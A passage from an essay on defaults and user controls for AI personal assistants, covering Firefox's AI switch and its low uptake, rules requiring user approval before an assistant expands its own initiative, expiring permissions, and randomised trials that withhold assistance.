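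The kind of mistake a default causes matters as well as the number. Users notice unwanted messages and have a reason to look for the off switch, but they may never know they missed useful ones. This favours making occasional offers of help opt-out, provided that each message includes an easy way to stop them. However, people may not notice unwanted monitoring, so access to a microphone or inbox should be opt-in.

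### Firefox's switch for AI features

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, faced a backlash from users when its incoming chief executive talked about adding AI. It responded by adding AI controls to the desktop version of Firefox 148, released from 24 February 2026, according to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*. A single switch blocks current and future generative AI features, along with pop-ups promoting them. Users can also control translation, image descriptions in PDFs, tab grouping, link previews and a sidebar chatbot individually.

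Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* explains that each feature can be available (visible and ready to use), enabled (the user has opted in) or blocked. The main switch, which blocks the features, is off by default, so people see them unless they opt out, though they need not use them. Turning the switch on does not block older kinds of machine learning, or AI services on websites or in extensions that connect to outside providers.

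Few people used the controls. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla chief executive Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports that in the months after launch about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely and 3 per cent turned off specific features, but warns against concluding from this that people love AI.

The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* goes further and claims that the rest left everything on. But a feature left "available" may never have run. The article also suggests that most people who demanded a switch didn't follow through or found some features useful. That can't be inferred from the figures, because the people who complained may always have been a small group. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so if the 1 per cent applies to all of them, about 2 million people turned AI off.

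Firefox's switch also covers future features, so Mozilla cannot get around a user's refusal by launching something new. Personal assistants could copy this. A user who turns off unrequested messages should not start receiving a new kind after an update.

Firefox also puts its most integrated assistant in a separate Smart Window, which was still in beta in September 2026. According to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, the assistant can use open tabs and browsing history if users give permission, and they can switch the window back when they finish. The window itself shows which mode they are in, so they don't need to remember a setting.

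### Safeguards against drift

A user's settings will not protect her for long if the assistant can gradually change them. One safeguard is to let the assistant reduce its own initiative but require it to ask the user before increasing it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes that changes reducing an agent's authority can take effect at once, while changes expanding it need the owner's approval. Tang and colleagues similarly want agents to step down from acting to assisting or asking when confidence is low or risk is high.

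In the earlier worked example, the threshold for acting without asking fell from 62.5 to 25 per cent as complaints faded. Under this rule, the assistant would have had to ask the user before lowering it, in words she could understand, such as "May I start moving appointments without checking with you?"

The user might approve a step up out of habit, so the assistant should ask rarely and show her recent cases when it does. The rule could also make an assistant too cautious, since it can step down freely but needs permission to step back up. An assistant that steps down from acting to asking will also interrupt more, so the user still needs a limit on questions. Yang's proposal includes no implementation or user study. SpotMe enforced a ceiling that the model could not raise, but only for a single session, which left little time for drift.

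Permissions can also expire, as they would for autonomous work under Microsoft's draft code. Tang and colleagues would record an expiry date with each permission. Yang would give agents short-lived credentials, and the system would refuse to act once they lapsed. But for a user with 12 permissions, monthly expiry would mean 144 renewals a year, compared with 12 for yearly expiry. With yearly expiry, the assistant could also let unused permissions lapse without asking. Neither paper tests whether expiry prevents drift.

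Randomly withholding some help has a much better record, though mostly outside personal assistants. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a micro-randomised trial of HeartSteps, an app for cardiac rehabilitation patients. Twice a day for about three months, the system sends each patient a suggestion to be active with a probability of 0.5, and a Fitbit tracks the patient's activity. Each patient therefore has about 180 decision points, and receives no suggestion at roughly half of them. The researchers are using the data to prepare a system that will learn when to send suggestions.

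The method also works for feedback on a skill. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised with an AI, and after each session the system randomly picked one of four kinds of review. Two included AI feedback, so students went without it after about half their sessions.

A personal assistant could withhold far less. Suppose it finds 300 things a year worth mentioning to each user and stays silent about 5 per cent of them, or 15. If people deal with 90 per cent of such things when reminded and 80 per cent when not, chance could easily hide the difference for one user. Across 1,000 users, there would be 15,000 withheld reminders, enough for the company to see the difference clearly and tell whether its reminders help.

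Users should know about the experiment and be able to leave it, and it should exclude anything serious. The assistant could delay some messages until the evening rather than withhold them entirely. These trials usually measure short-term effects, so they are less suited to detecting a slow loss of skill.

The assistant could also show the user how much its help has disrupted her over time. A monthly statement, which is only an idea so far, might show that it interrupted her 60 times in January and 140 times in March, while she used 40 suggestions in each month. Each interruption might have seemed reasonable, but the totals would reveal the trend. Tang and colleagues recommend that researchers measure interruptions per hour, ignored suggestions, and the time people take to get back to work, and a product could show users the same figures. Luo and colleagues charged people for each AI move,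 but they had no group that got the help free, so their experiment can't show whether a visible charge changes behaviour.

### The work of adjusting settings

All these controls may create more work for people who wanted an assistant to reduce it. SpotMe's channels, ceilings and kinds of support allow more than 3,000 combinations. Its users had 20 to 25 minutes to explore them with a researcher present, yet most left the kinds of support unchanged. Some wanted even finer controls, such as an exception for serious mistakes, which would have added more work.

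It helps to offer a few broad controls first and make the rest less prominent. The dentist's patient could decide what the assistant may read, whether it may message her first, and what it must never do without asking. Firefox's single switch lets people who want no AI turn off every AI feature at once, and they can still turn the ones they like back on.

The assistant can also suggest a setting when it becomes relevant. After the user dismisses three alerts about private appointments, it could ask whether to stop sending them. She would answer one question instead of searching a menu, and the setting would change only if she agreed. The question is itself an interruption, so it should count toward any limit she has set on them.

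The objection still holds for people who never change anything. In the retirement plans, people with higher incomes were more likely to change their contributions and their investments. If assistants follow the same pattern, detailed settings will mostly benefit people who are already good at looking after their own interests, and everyone else will depend on the default the company chooses.
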